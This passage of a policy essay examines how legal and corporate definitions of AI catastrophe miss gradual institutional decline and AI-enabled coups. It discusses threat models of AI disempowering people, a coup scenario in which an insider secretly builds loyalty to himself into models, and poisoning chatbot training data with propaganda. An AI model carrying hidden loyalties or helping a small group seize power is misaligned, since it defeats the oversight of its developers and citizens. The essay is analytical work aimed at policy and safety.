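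This gradual process ends in deaths and destruction far above any threshold. California's definition might cover the final cyberattack, but not the fifteen years of gradual harm that made it so deadly. A developer could correctly conclude that its model couldn't attack a power grid, yet never ask whether the model was making society less able to recover from an attack.

Kasirzadeh considered the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replied that the world is now much more connected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. This reply is only partly convincing, because connections also help countries recover, for example by sharing vaccines. The objection matters less at the national level, where a collapse would be a catastrophe even if neighbouring countries later helped to rebuild.

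### Why institutions serve people at all

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how AI could erode institutions without a triggering event. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work to run. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work. If AI replaced most of that work, only votes and consumer choice would keep these systems serving people, and both would be weaker than they are now.

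Pay for work has made up about 60% of American output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies produce what ordinary people want because ordinary people earn money. If AI did most of the work, more of the income would go to whoever owned the AI, and companies would have less reason to produce for everyone else. A firm that kept people in charge of its decisions might lose to one that let AI make them. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make it easier for AI to take them.

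The argument about the state draws on the political scientist Charles Tilly's work on how governments came to respond to their citizens. Governments needed taxes and soldiers, and later educated workers, so they had to give citizens something in return. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue. Rentier states tax their citizens less, and can use this income to keep the loyalty of the elite and the army while ignoring most other people.

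Governments need people to carry out their orders. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an army can let others overthrow a government that has treated it badly. Officials can often use some discretion when applying a harsh rule. If AI systems did this work, they would remove this check on government power unless their designers had built in some equivalent.

Culture has always depended on people to spread ideas, so ideas that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed ideas among themselves, an idea could spread even if it harmed the people who held it. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly sceptical response, accepts that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive, and that this constraint would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete.

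Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people have little say over the economy or the state but may live comfortably, even better than today. Absolute disempowerment means they can't meet their basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a path to the absolute form in which capable AI leads to job losses and people can't afford to survive. A country could lose its independent courts and press even if disempowerment were only relative and most people still had jobs.

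### One country over fifteen years

In a hypothetical democracy of 20 million people, the government gets most of its money from taxes on wages. Its tax office, benefits agency and lower courts begin to use AI for routine cases, then stop replacing staff who retire. Regional newspapers do the same. After eight years, a third of the officials remain, and most towns have no reporter who attends trials or council meetings.

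Much of this may be an improvement. People might receive a benefit decision in two days instead of six weeks. But fewer people inside the government can refuse an improper order or tell a journalist about it, and there are fewer journalists to tell. If a minister orders extra tax inspections of companies that advertise in opposition newspapers, an AI system may simply carry them out.

Outsiders could observe the number of officials and court reporters, the share of decisions that no person reviewed, and how often appeals succeed. The country could reverse course by hiring people or by giving everyone a right to have a person decide their case. Reversing course gets harder with time, because a judge or tax inspector takes years to train and the people who could train new ones are retiring.

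Meanwhile, a smaller share of tax revenue comes from workers. Say the economy produces 100 units of income in the first year, of which 60 are wages taxed at 30%, and 40 are income from capital, such as profits, taxed at 20%. The government collects 18 units from wages and 8 from capital, so workers provide 69% of its revenue. By the fifteenth year, AI has doubled the economy to 200 units, but wages are still 60. The government now collects 18 units from wages and 28 from capital. Its revenue has risen by 77%, and the share that workers provide has fallen to 39%.

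Total wages have not fallen and the government is much richer, so there is no loss of money to compare with a threshold. But the government now depends far less on the country's workers. Anyone could follow this change in the annual tax statistics. Sales taxes, which this example leaves out, would slow the change because they depend on people having money to spend.

The government could respond by taxing capital more and sharing out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could shift the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. A fund that citizens owned directly, and that ministers could not easily cut off, would reduce this danger. Norway is evidence that a government with a large income from oil can remain democratic, though it was a stable democracy before it found oil.

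In the last few years of the period, public pressure loses force. A general strike in the first year would have stopped tax collection and closed the courts, but by the fifteenth year most of this work would continue without the strikers. Police use AI surveillance to identify protest organisers before a protest begins. The government appoints loyal judges, then ignores a ruling it dislikes, and few people hear about it.

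This stage is harder to observe than the earlier ones. Researchers can check whether the government obeys court rulings, which democracy indices partly track, and whether strikes still win concessions. But governments ignored courts and strikers long before AI, so a fall in either measure would not show that AI was the cause. An election could still reverse the decline, as long as officials count the votes honestly and the winner can control the automated agencies.

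People can lose economic weight and still keep political power. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are wary of cutting their pensions, because they vote. This is a good reason to doubt that the third stage must follow from the second, but it is not conclusive, because pensioners live in states that still need the labour of other voters. Nobody knows how politicians would treat an electorate whose work the state hardly needed.

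Even if the whole sequence happened, it would be hard to tell which AI model had contributed materially to it. The tax office may have used one company's model and the newspapers another's, while ministers took the most damaging decisions, which AI would have made easier and less risky for them.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for treating the public as onlookers. Jedlička argues that the feedback in their accounts only makes matters worse, whereas real societies also push back. For example, English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than they were. Public blame also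 matters, and people may blame AI for job losses it didn't cause.

Jedlička adds that countries will differ. The European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, may absorb the shock better than the United States, and China's government can control both the technology and what people say about it. These differences are a serious problem for Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the loss of influence would be global and permanent, but much less of one for a claim about a single country, since some countries could do badly while others do well.

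Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance. They note that the influence one system has over another can work for or against the public. Governments regulate companies, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. They also expect countries that hold back to be at a competitive disadvantage. Christiano expected popular movements for reform but thought most would be badly directed. The Luddites, English workers who broke machines, did not stop mechanisation. Still, Jedlička is right that accounts of gradual decline include too little about conflict. Resistance could preserve institutions, or it could turn into violence that does more immediate damage than the slow decline would have.

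Another reason for doubt is that people would keep legal authority. Shareholders would still own the companies, and ministers could still switch off a system they disliked. The reply is that people can keep formal authority but lose real control. A minister who relies on AI to draft a law, explain the existing law and predict the effects may have no practical basis for disagreeing with it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, compared this to kings who lost their real power and became figureheads while still nominally owning a great deal. He also said that people would not necessarily lose their property rights.

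The comparison with English kings is weaker than it looks, because they lost much of their power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution, which few people at the time could have overlooked. Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment is convincing only if AI systems don't do what their owners want or a small group of people ends up with the power. If AI systems obey their owners, it's hard to see why all the owners would lose control. But this gives the citizens of one country little reassurance, because their courts and press are no better off if a president and a few executives control the AI.

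AI could also strengthen institutions. Courts with long backlogs could hear cases sooner, reporters could search millions of leaked documents, and poor litigants could get competent legal advice. Kulveit and colleagues accept that automated government might bring less petty corruption and better public services. They also propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests where people could no longer keep up. Someone who loses in court should be able to understand the decision and challenge it before a person with the power to change it. A court could become less accountable in this way even as it got faster, and statistics on its backlog would not show the loss of accountability.

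The lack of numbers is a harder criticism to answer. None of the four accounts includes an estimate of how likely institutional decline is in a given country or when it would happen. The figures in Kasirzadeh's story are illustrative, and the time axis on her graph of rising risk has no units. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, but that is one person's judgement about humanity as a whole, not about a particular country.

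Kasirzadeh responds to the criticism that her model is too complex by saying that the world is complex too, and that the model encourages people to build better monitoring. This does not make the model testable, because if prosperity and stagnation are both compatible with hidden decline, no ordinary economic result can count against it. Kulveit and colleagues come closer to a test by proposing indicators, such as AI's share of national output, the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the complexity of legislation. But they don't say what level of any indicator would confirm the danger. Without such thresholds, the accounts give reasons to watch certain trends but little basis for a forecast.

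### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The evidence so far is thin and mixed. Workers' share of output in US businesses outside farming fell to about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues expect this share to fall, but most of the decline since 2000 happened before 2015, when few companies made much use of AI, so AI can't be the main cause.

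Business Insider cut about a fifth of its staff in May 2025, and its chief executive told employees that the company was going "all-in on AI". She also blamed falling website traffic. The case fits the idea that competition pushes newsrooms towards AI, but one company's redundancies are weak evidence of whether a country's press can still hold its government to account.

Albania went furthest in giving AI a public role, at least symbolically. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Supporters of automated government could cite that aim, while critics could object that parliament would have difficulty questioning such a minister. Rama remained legally responsible for what the system did.

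There is also evidence that people respond. Jedlička lists hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data and union campaigns against AI in the creative industries, but accepts that current protests are too small to halt AI's spread. Legislatures have responded too, although the concessions in state laws on frontier models show that regulated parties can influence the response.

Nothing in this section shows that AI has already weakened a country's institutions in the way these accounts describe. But one would not expect clear signs this early. In the example of the imaginary country, the first eight years looked mostly like better public services.

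### A sudden seizure of power

AI could also harm institutions quickly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, especially soldiers and officials. If AI could do their work, plotters would need to persuade far fewer people.

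The paper describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could insist that military AI systems obey him personally instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could secretly build loyalty to himself into its models, which the government and army might then adopt without knowing about that loyalty. Or a few people could have sole access to the most capable systems and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into the computers of anyone who could stop them.

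People's reluctance to carry out orders can matter a great deal, as it did in South Korea. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote against the declaration, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after he announced it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. Automated forces that obeyed the president might have sealed the building within minutes.

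A coup can succeed without killing anyone, as when Thailand's army took power in 2006. Suppose a president uses AI-controlled drones and police systems to detain 40 legislators and judges overnight, takes the main broadcasters off the air and cancels the next election. This could be the worst thing to happen to the country in a century, even if nobody dies and little property is damaged.

Such a coup would satisfy California's single-incident rule but fall far below its threshold. It would also fit the law's pathways badly. The systems act under human oversight because the president directs them, and since they obey him, they may not have evaded anyone's control. A model with secret loyalties might be an exception, because obeying a plotter against its developer's wishes could arguably count as evading the developer's control.

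The table sets the coup beside three other cases, sorted by speed and by type of harm.

| | Mainly deaths, injuries or property damage | Mainly damage to institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | An AI model destroys $2 billion of property in a cyberattack | A president uses AI-controlled forces to seize power overnight |
| Gradual | AI frauds cost 200,000 people $3 billion over a year | Courts and the press lose their independence over ten years |

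California's definition clearly covers only the cyberattack. Dropping the single-incident rule might extend it to the frauds, but not the coup. To cover the coup, legislators would have to count the loss of constitutional government as a harm in itself and add a pathway for AI that helps someone seize power.

A coup would be much easier to recognise than a slow decline, because it happens on a particular date and usually breaks specific laws. A slow decline can also make a coup easier. In the imaginary country, a president who attempted a coup in the first year would have needed thousands of officials and police officers to cooperate. By the fifteenth year, most of the officials would have gone, and if AI had replaced the police as well, few people would be left to refuse.

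## Definitions that count damage to institutions

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, counts harm to rights and to society. A bill in the US Senate mentions civil liberties, and Dutch officials score damage to democracy when they compare national risks. None of these definitions requires a death or a damaged building, but each relies on a developer, a regulator or a panel of experts to judge how bad the damage is.

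### Systemic risks and serious incidents in EU law

The Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, classify a risk as "systemic" if it meets three conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build products on a model.

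This definition has no threshold for deaths or money, doesn't require a single incident and has no list of causal pathways. A ten-year decline of a country's courts and press could count as harm to society as a whole, even if no one event stood out. The condition about advanced capabilities is the bigger obstacle to counting such a decline. If regional newspapers replace their reporters with a cheap model two years behind the best ones, the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models, so it isn't systemic in the legal sense. Much of the erosion described in the previous section would need only such models.

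The reference to the EU market is also odd, because taken literally it means that even harm to fundamental rights counts only if it significantly affects the market. The EU passed the Act largely under its power to regulate trade between members, which probably explains the wording. A judge probably wouldn't require proof of lost trade before accepting that a rigged election was serious, but a company could use the wording to argue that it may leave a political risk out of its assessment.

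The Act's term for harm that has already happened is "serious incident", meaning an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A single death meets this definition, so the threshold is far lower than California's for catastrophic risk.

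Courts, elections and the press aren't on that list, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects much of what they do. It guarantees the right to an independent tribunal and requires respect for the freedom and pluralism of the media. A lawyer could therefore present damage to a court as a breach of the rights of the people who appear before it. This argument works if an AI system wrongs particular people, for example by ranking asylum appeals according to nationality. It works less well if a court has slowly lost its experienced judges, because there may be no single decision that breached anyone's rights.

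In September 2025 the Commission narrowed this part of the definition in draft guidance for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Companies would have to report only breaches that significantly interfere with Charter rights on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). An example would be a credit-scoring system that excludes people who live in certain places. Thousands of small refusals could therefore qualify together, whereas California's single-incident rule would probably exclude them. The guidance doesn't cover general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that lawmakers have since postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

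### Four named risks in the Code of Practice

Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations, order changes and impose fines, whether or not they signed the code.

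The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code, which its drafters expected to apply to 5 to 15 companies. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. California's pathways overlap with much of this list but omit manipulation. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. According to the Code, the abilities involved could undermine democratic processes.

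A campaign that used a model to hold a separate conversation with each of five million undecided voters would fit this definition, and one that targeted a dozen senior judges might too. But the word "strategic" suggests that somebody, or perhaps the model itself, is trying to change what people think. If the press shrinks because AI is cheaper than reporters, that doesn't fit, since nobody set out to distort anything.

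That kind of decline could still be assessed under a more open-ended step, in which signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The examples they must draw on include risks to democratic processes and freedom of expression, and risks from concentration of power. The company then decides which of these risks are systemic, partly by considering how quickly each could materialise, whether it could set off other risks and how hard it would be to reverse. Gradual erosion would be slow, but it could set off other risks and be hard to reverse, and it can qualify because speed isn't an essential condition. However, each risk a company accepts as systemic brings more work, which gives it a motive to conclude that a diffuse political risk doesn't qualify.

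### How a developer judges severity

For each systemic risk, a signatory to the Code writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers outside evidence, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The Code has no fixed scale for severity, so a signatory may use words such as "moderate" or "critical", a grid of likelihood against impact, or ranges of percentages and euros.

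The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must explain why a model at a given tier would be acceptable and leave a margin for error. It may not release the model if the risk is unacceptable. For other risks, such as those to democratic processes generally, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

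A company might test manipulation by having 2,000 people discuss a referendum with its model while another 2,000 read a leaflet. If 3% of the leaflet readers change their vote and 7% of those who used the model do, the model adds four percentage points. In a country with 10 million voters, a campaign that used the model to reach a fifth of them would shift 80,000 more votes than the leaflet would. That effect could be moderate or critical, depending on how close the result is and whether the other side uses the same tool, which a test of the model can't determine. One company might set its limit at three points and another at ten, and both could give plausible reasons.

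The signatories have found this hard. At a meeting described in CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, their taskforce was still discussing how to define realistic scenarios for manipulation.

A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of the law on fundamental rights. It must give the incident's start and end dates, or its best approximation if they are unclear. Allowing approximate dates leaves some room for harm that builds up, but the company must still recognise an incident before the deadline starts.

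### Civil liberties in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The closest American equivalent is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced that September. It lists several kinds of "adverse AI incident", including loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", but sets no threshold for any of them.

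The "and" in the wording could mean that all three kinds of erosion must occur together, so surveillance that made public protest impossible would not count if competition and jobs were unaffected. The sponsors almost certainly meant any of the three, and replacing "and" with "or" would make that clear. "Incident" is also an awkward word for an erosion.

These problems matter less than they would in California's law, because the bill uses the definition to decide what to test for. A new testing programme in the Department of Energy would collect data on how likely each advanced system is to cause an adverse incident. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. Anyone who deployed such a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day, but there would be no fine for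 causing the harms in the definition, such as eroding civil liberties.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* described the bill as requiring testing and approval before deployment. It quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill doesn't require a model to pass any test. But Ball's worry is reasonable, because the definition is so broad that the department could always find more to ask about, and repeated requests for material could delay a release for a long time.

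It's also unclear what a laboratory test could reveal about civil liberties. An evaluator can measure how well a model picks out protest organisers from a million messages, but not whether a police force will use it that way. The bill partly deals with this by requiring the Secretary of Energy to send Congress a plan for federal oversight and update it every year. The plan must evaluate AI's potential to undermine civil liberties and threaten competition. A yearly assessment suits slow harm better than a one-off test. However, the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which is too short to follow a full ten-year decline.

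### Persuasion and manipulation in company policies

OpenAI counted persuasion among the main dangers of its models until April 2025. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each from "low" to "critical". The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), doesn't include persuasion among its three tracked areas or the areas set aside for further research. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

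OpenAI also adopted new criteria for deciding which risks to track. The harm must be severe by the company's high standard, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow loss of trust in elections would be hard to measure or to classify as severe by that standard, however difficult it was to reverse.

Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal of persuasion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called it the one big change he was "definitely not okay with", because he thought persuasion was among the best features of the first version and other companies' policies lacked it. A company that tracks an ability tests for it before release and adds safeguards if the model is too capable, while rules on use operate mostly after release. A ban on campaigning will stop a party that buys access openly, but it may not stop a foreign intelligence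 service, which would probably hide its identity.

Five months later Google moved in the opposite direction. Its safety framework now covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The April 2026 update keeps manipulation among the misuse risks, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* in the newsletter frontierrisk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gives manipulation its own capability level, alongside those for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

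Google DeepMind (2026) called this level "exploratory" in March and described how it tests for manipulation. Researchers record what participants believe, then randomly assign them to use no AI, talk to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or talk to a model without those instructions. They then measure the participants' beliefs and behaviour again. They also track how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds. These tests can measure how a conversation affects one person, but not what happens to a country where people also talk to their friends and rival campaigns respond.

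The two companies differ less in Europe, because both signed the Code and so must assess harmful manipulation there. Neither company's policy treats the unintended weakening of courts or newspapers as a danger to track.

### How the Dutch score damage to democracy

Governments have been comparing different kinds of harm for much longer than AI companies have. In the Netherlands, a network of research institutes assesses national risks for the government. Analysts write a scenario for each risk, such as a flood or a cyberattack, and judge how likely it is over the next five years. They grade its impact on more than a dozen criteria, from A (limited) to E (catastrophic). For deaths, an E means more than 10,000, and for costs it means more than €50 billion.

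One criterion is damage to the democratic constitutional state. Analysts can't count this damage, so they judge which parts of the democratic order a scenario would harm, such as elected bodies, public administration, or citizens' rights and freedoms, and how serious and lasting the harm would be. A scenario that disrupted one ministry for a few days would get a low grade, while one that disabled several institutions for years could get an E, the highest grade, even if nobody died.

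Analysts then combine the grades into an overall impact, and their method strongly affects how institutional harm ranks. In a simplified version, every criterion could have equal weight and each grade could be worth three times the one below, so that an A scores 1 point, a D scores 27 and an E scores 81. A ten-year decline of the courts and press that scored an E for democracy and no points on other criteria would get 81 points. A flood that scored a D each for deaths, injuries, costs and disruption of daily life would get 108. The flood would rank higher, even though the decline received the worst possible grade for democracy. A minister would therefore need to see the separate grades as well as the total.

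The 2022 Dutch assessment did not treat AI as a separate category. AI could appear as a tool in, for example, a scenario about cyberattacks or foreign interference in politics. This makes sense for planners, who need to prepare for damage whatever its cause. But a decline with no attacker, in which offices stop replacing staff, is harder to turn into a scenario with a beginning and an end.

Britain's Chronic Risks Analysis includes AI among more than two dozen long-term challenges but gives none of them a score. A minister therefore can't use it to decide whether £100 million would be better spent on addressing AI's effect on public life or on flood defences. The Dutch grade for democracy gives people a specific judgement to dispute if they think it is wrong.

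| Definition or method | Institutional harm it covers | How large the harm must be | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | Effects on fundamental rights and society as a whole | "Significant impact" on the EU market | Developer, then the AI Office |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights | No number | Company, then regulators |
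| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Erosion of civil liberties, competition and labour markets | "Significant" | Department of Energy |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Systematic changes to beliefs and behaviour through misuse | "Substantially" | Google |
| Dutch risk assessment | Damage to the democratic constitutional state | Grades A to E | Panel of analysts |
| UK Chronic Risks Analysis | Long-term effects of AI, described in words | No score | Officials |

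### What democracy indices measure

A legislature that wanted to measure institutional decline could use the indices that political scientists already publish. V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks several thousand experts about their own countries or those they study, including whether the government complies with court rulings it dislikes and whether journalists censor themselves. Usually at least five experts answer each question for a given country and year. A statistical model then adjusts for some experts being stricter than others and gives a range of uncertainty around each score. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the quality of elections with civil liberties, equality before the law, and the limits that courts and parliament place on the government.

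The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company, scores how democratic countries are using 60 questions in five categories: elections, the functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. Its analysts, relying partly on opinion polls, score most answers as 0, 0.5 or 1, then average the category scores to get a total score out of 10. The EIU calls a country a "full democracy" if it scores above 8.

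In 2016 the United States fell from 8.05 to 7.98 in the Economist Intelligence Unit's (EIU) Democracy Index and became a "flawed democracy". The EIU blamed a long decline in public trust. The whole drop came from the "functioning of government" category, which has 14 questions. A half-point change in one answer in that category moves the total by 0.07, so a single answer was enough to reclassify the country. This sensitivity is harmless in a magazine ranking, but a law that fined a company or suspended a model when a country's score fell below a threshold would put great pressure on whoever scored that answer.

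Experts may also share a bias. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng used measures that require less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of the global decline that expert ratings had recorded. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem researchers replied that they found little evidence of such a bias, and that modern leaders often weaken democracy in ways these measures miss, for example by packing a court while still holding elections. That reply is persuasive for particular countries, but it also implies that expert judgement is hardest to replace for the most important changes.

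Even a perfect index of democracy would not identify the cause of a decline. Hungary's score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from about three-quarters to about a third between 2009 and 2023, and modern AI had almost nothing to do with it. If another country's score now fell from 0.80 to 0.70 while its government adopted AI, elected a populist and went through a recession, nobody could say how much of the fall was due to AI. Researchers could compare many countries that adopted AI at different times, but this would at best give an average effect. A regulator could not use it to determine whether one company's model had made a material contribution in one country.

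### Harms that never become an incident

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, drawing on rules for epidemics, banks and nuclear accidents, and applies them to ten cases. The criteria worked well for sudden events with an identifiable cause, such as a cyber-espionage campaign by state-sponsored hackers who used Anthropic's Claude.

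The numerical descriptions in the five-level severity scale worked less well for psychological harm and for sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented. At its peak, the Grok chatbot was producing about 6,700 such images an hour. Any one image might rate only 2 or 3, but Gomez and colleagues rated the whole pattern at 4 or 5. When they used the numerical descriptions, however, neither the psychological harm nor the deepfakes reached level 4 in any single category, because the scale had no good way to describe distress, dependence or loss of dignity. They still classed both cases as needing escalation after grouping the incidents by cause, which suggests that the assessors' judgement made up for gaps in the scale.

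They concluded that definitions were particularly lacking for large-scale manipulation and psychological harm, and that rule-makers therefore tend to write triggers for the harms they already know how to define. Definitions of loss of control also differ. Stix and colleagues point out that the EU's Code allows for people to regain control, while the *International AI Safety Report*, a study by experts from many countries, describes a loss with no clear path back. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition is far looser and would cover any system that behaves "contrary to its instruction". Stix and colleagues warn that unclear definitions could lead people to raise false alarms over minor failures.

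The study also criticises the EU's reference to breaches of fundamental rights. Before a developer could use it as a trigger, someone would have to list all the relevant obligations, decide what breaches each one, and work out what the breach would look like in the company's data. California's numerical thresholds are much easier to apply, but they miss moderate harm. The study favours something like the EU's rules for banks, which use several measures to decide whether an incident is major, including whether it affects more than 100,000 clients or lasts more than 24 hours. Those rules also add together incidents with the same root cause.

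Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for harms that are continuous and spread over a large population, with no clear start or end. They include the gradual erosion of reliable information. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of a mental health emergency such as psychosis or mania. Reports soon become meaningless if such a harm always triggers one, but the harm goes unnoticed if it never does.

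Their solution is to report changes in the rate. Banks do this with fraud. They never expect to eliminate it, so they set a tolerance and act when losses exceed it. Anthropic has measured something similar in 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude. It found a severe potential to disempower the user in fewer than one in 1,000, but the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A regulator could require a report if, say, the rate rose by half within a year.

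A rule like that could miss a slow decline. A rate that grew by 10% a year would never trigger it, but would be about two and a half times as high after ten years. The regulator would therefore also need to compare each year with a fixed starting point. Companies would first have to agree on what to measure, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's categories only partly overlap.

Monitoring chatbots would also miss much of the damage to institutions. In one of the ten cases, a network of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence published propaganda so that AI companies would train their models on it. An audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. Intelligence analysts, journalists and auditors uncovered the wider Russian campaign, and Gomez and colleagues think that even complete data from every AI developer would not have revealed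 it. For courts and public agencies, government records such as the results of appeals would provide the useful data.

### Turning institutional decline into money

Money is the obvious unit for comparing such damage with a threshold, and economists have estimated democracy's effect on economic output. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson studied 175 countries between 1960 and 2010. Countries often become democratic after an economic slump, so their output might have recovered anyway. The economists therefore adjusted for each country's output in the years before the change.

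They found that becoming a democracy raised output per person by about 0.8% in the first year and by about 20% in the long run. The long-run effect is much larger because about 96% of the gain carries over from one year to the next, and democracy adds a further 0.8% each year. With their exact figures, the gain levels off after decades at 0.787 ÷ (1 − 0.963), or about 21%.

Applying this to a partial decline means assuming that the effect works in reverse and in proportion. A country that moved one-twentieth of the way from democracy to autocracy would then eventually lose one-twentieth of 20%, or 1% of its output. In the United States, whose economy is about $31 trillion, that is roughly $300 billion a year, or $900 a person. This annual loss is about 300 times California's damage threshold and within the range that OpenAI calls severe harm. The first-year loss would be only about $12 billion,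 so the damage would look small when it was easiest to reverse.

California's law would probably count none of this lost output. The estimate is also very rough, because Acemoglu and his co-authors classed each country as either a democracy or not and so did not measure the effect of a partial decline. Such a decline would be hard to detect. If a typical democracy and a typical autocracy are 0.5 apart on V-Dem's index, a decline of one-twentieth of that distance is 0.025, which is probably smaller than the uncertainty in the score. A 1% fall in output could also have many other causes, such as the financial crisis that reduced American output by about 2.5% in 2009.

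A deeper problem is that the estimate comes from a period when every economy ran on human work. Acemoglu and his co-authors found signs that democracies grew partly because they invested more and provided more schooling and better health. If AI did most of the work, a government could neglect its citizens' education and health without losing much output. In the imaginary country described earlier, the economy doubled over the 15 years in which the courts and press lost their independence, so measuring the damage through output would show none.

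National output also excludes most of what people lose when institutions fail. A person who spends three years in prison because the courts no longer resist a minister loses far more than three years' wages, while the prison guards' wages count towards output.

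## How the definition changes estimates of risk

In May and June 2026, the median expert in one survey gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progressed slowly. Either number could be reported as the chance of an AI catastrophe, so readers need the definition and the deadline to interpret it.

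### Fifty deaths or a tenth of humanity

The survey was the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year project that collects forecasts from AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the public gave 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event ever happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would come by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. For experts, this implies an overall chance of very roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

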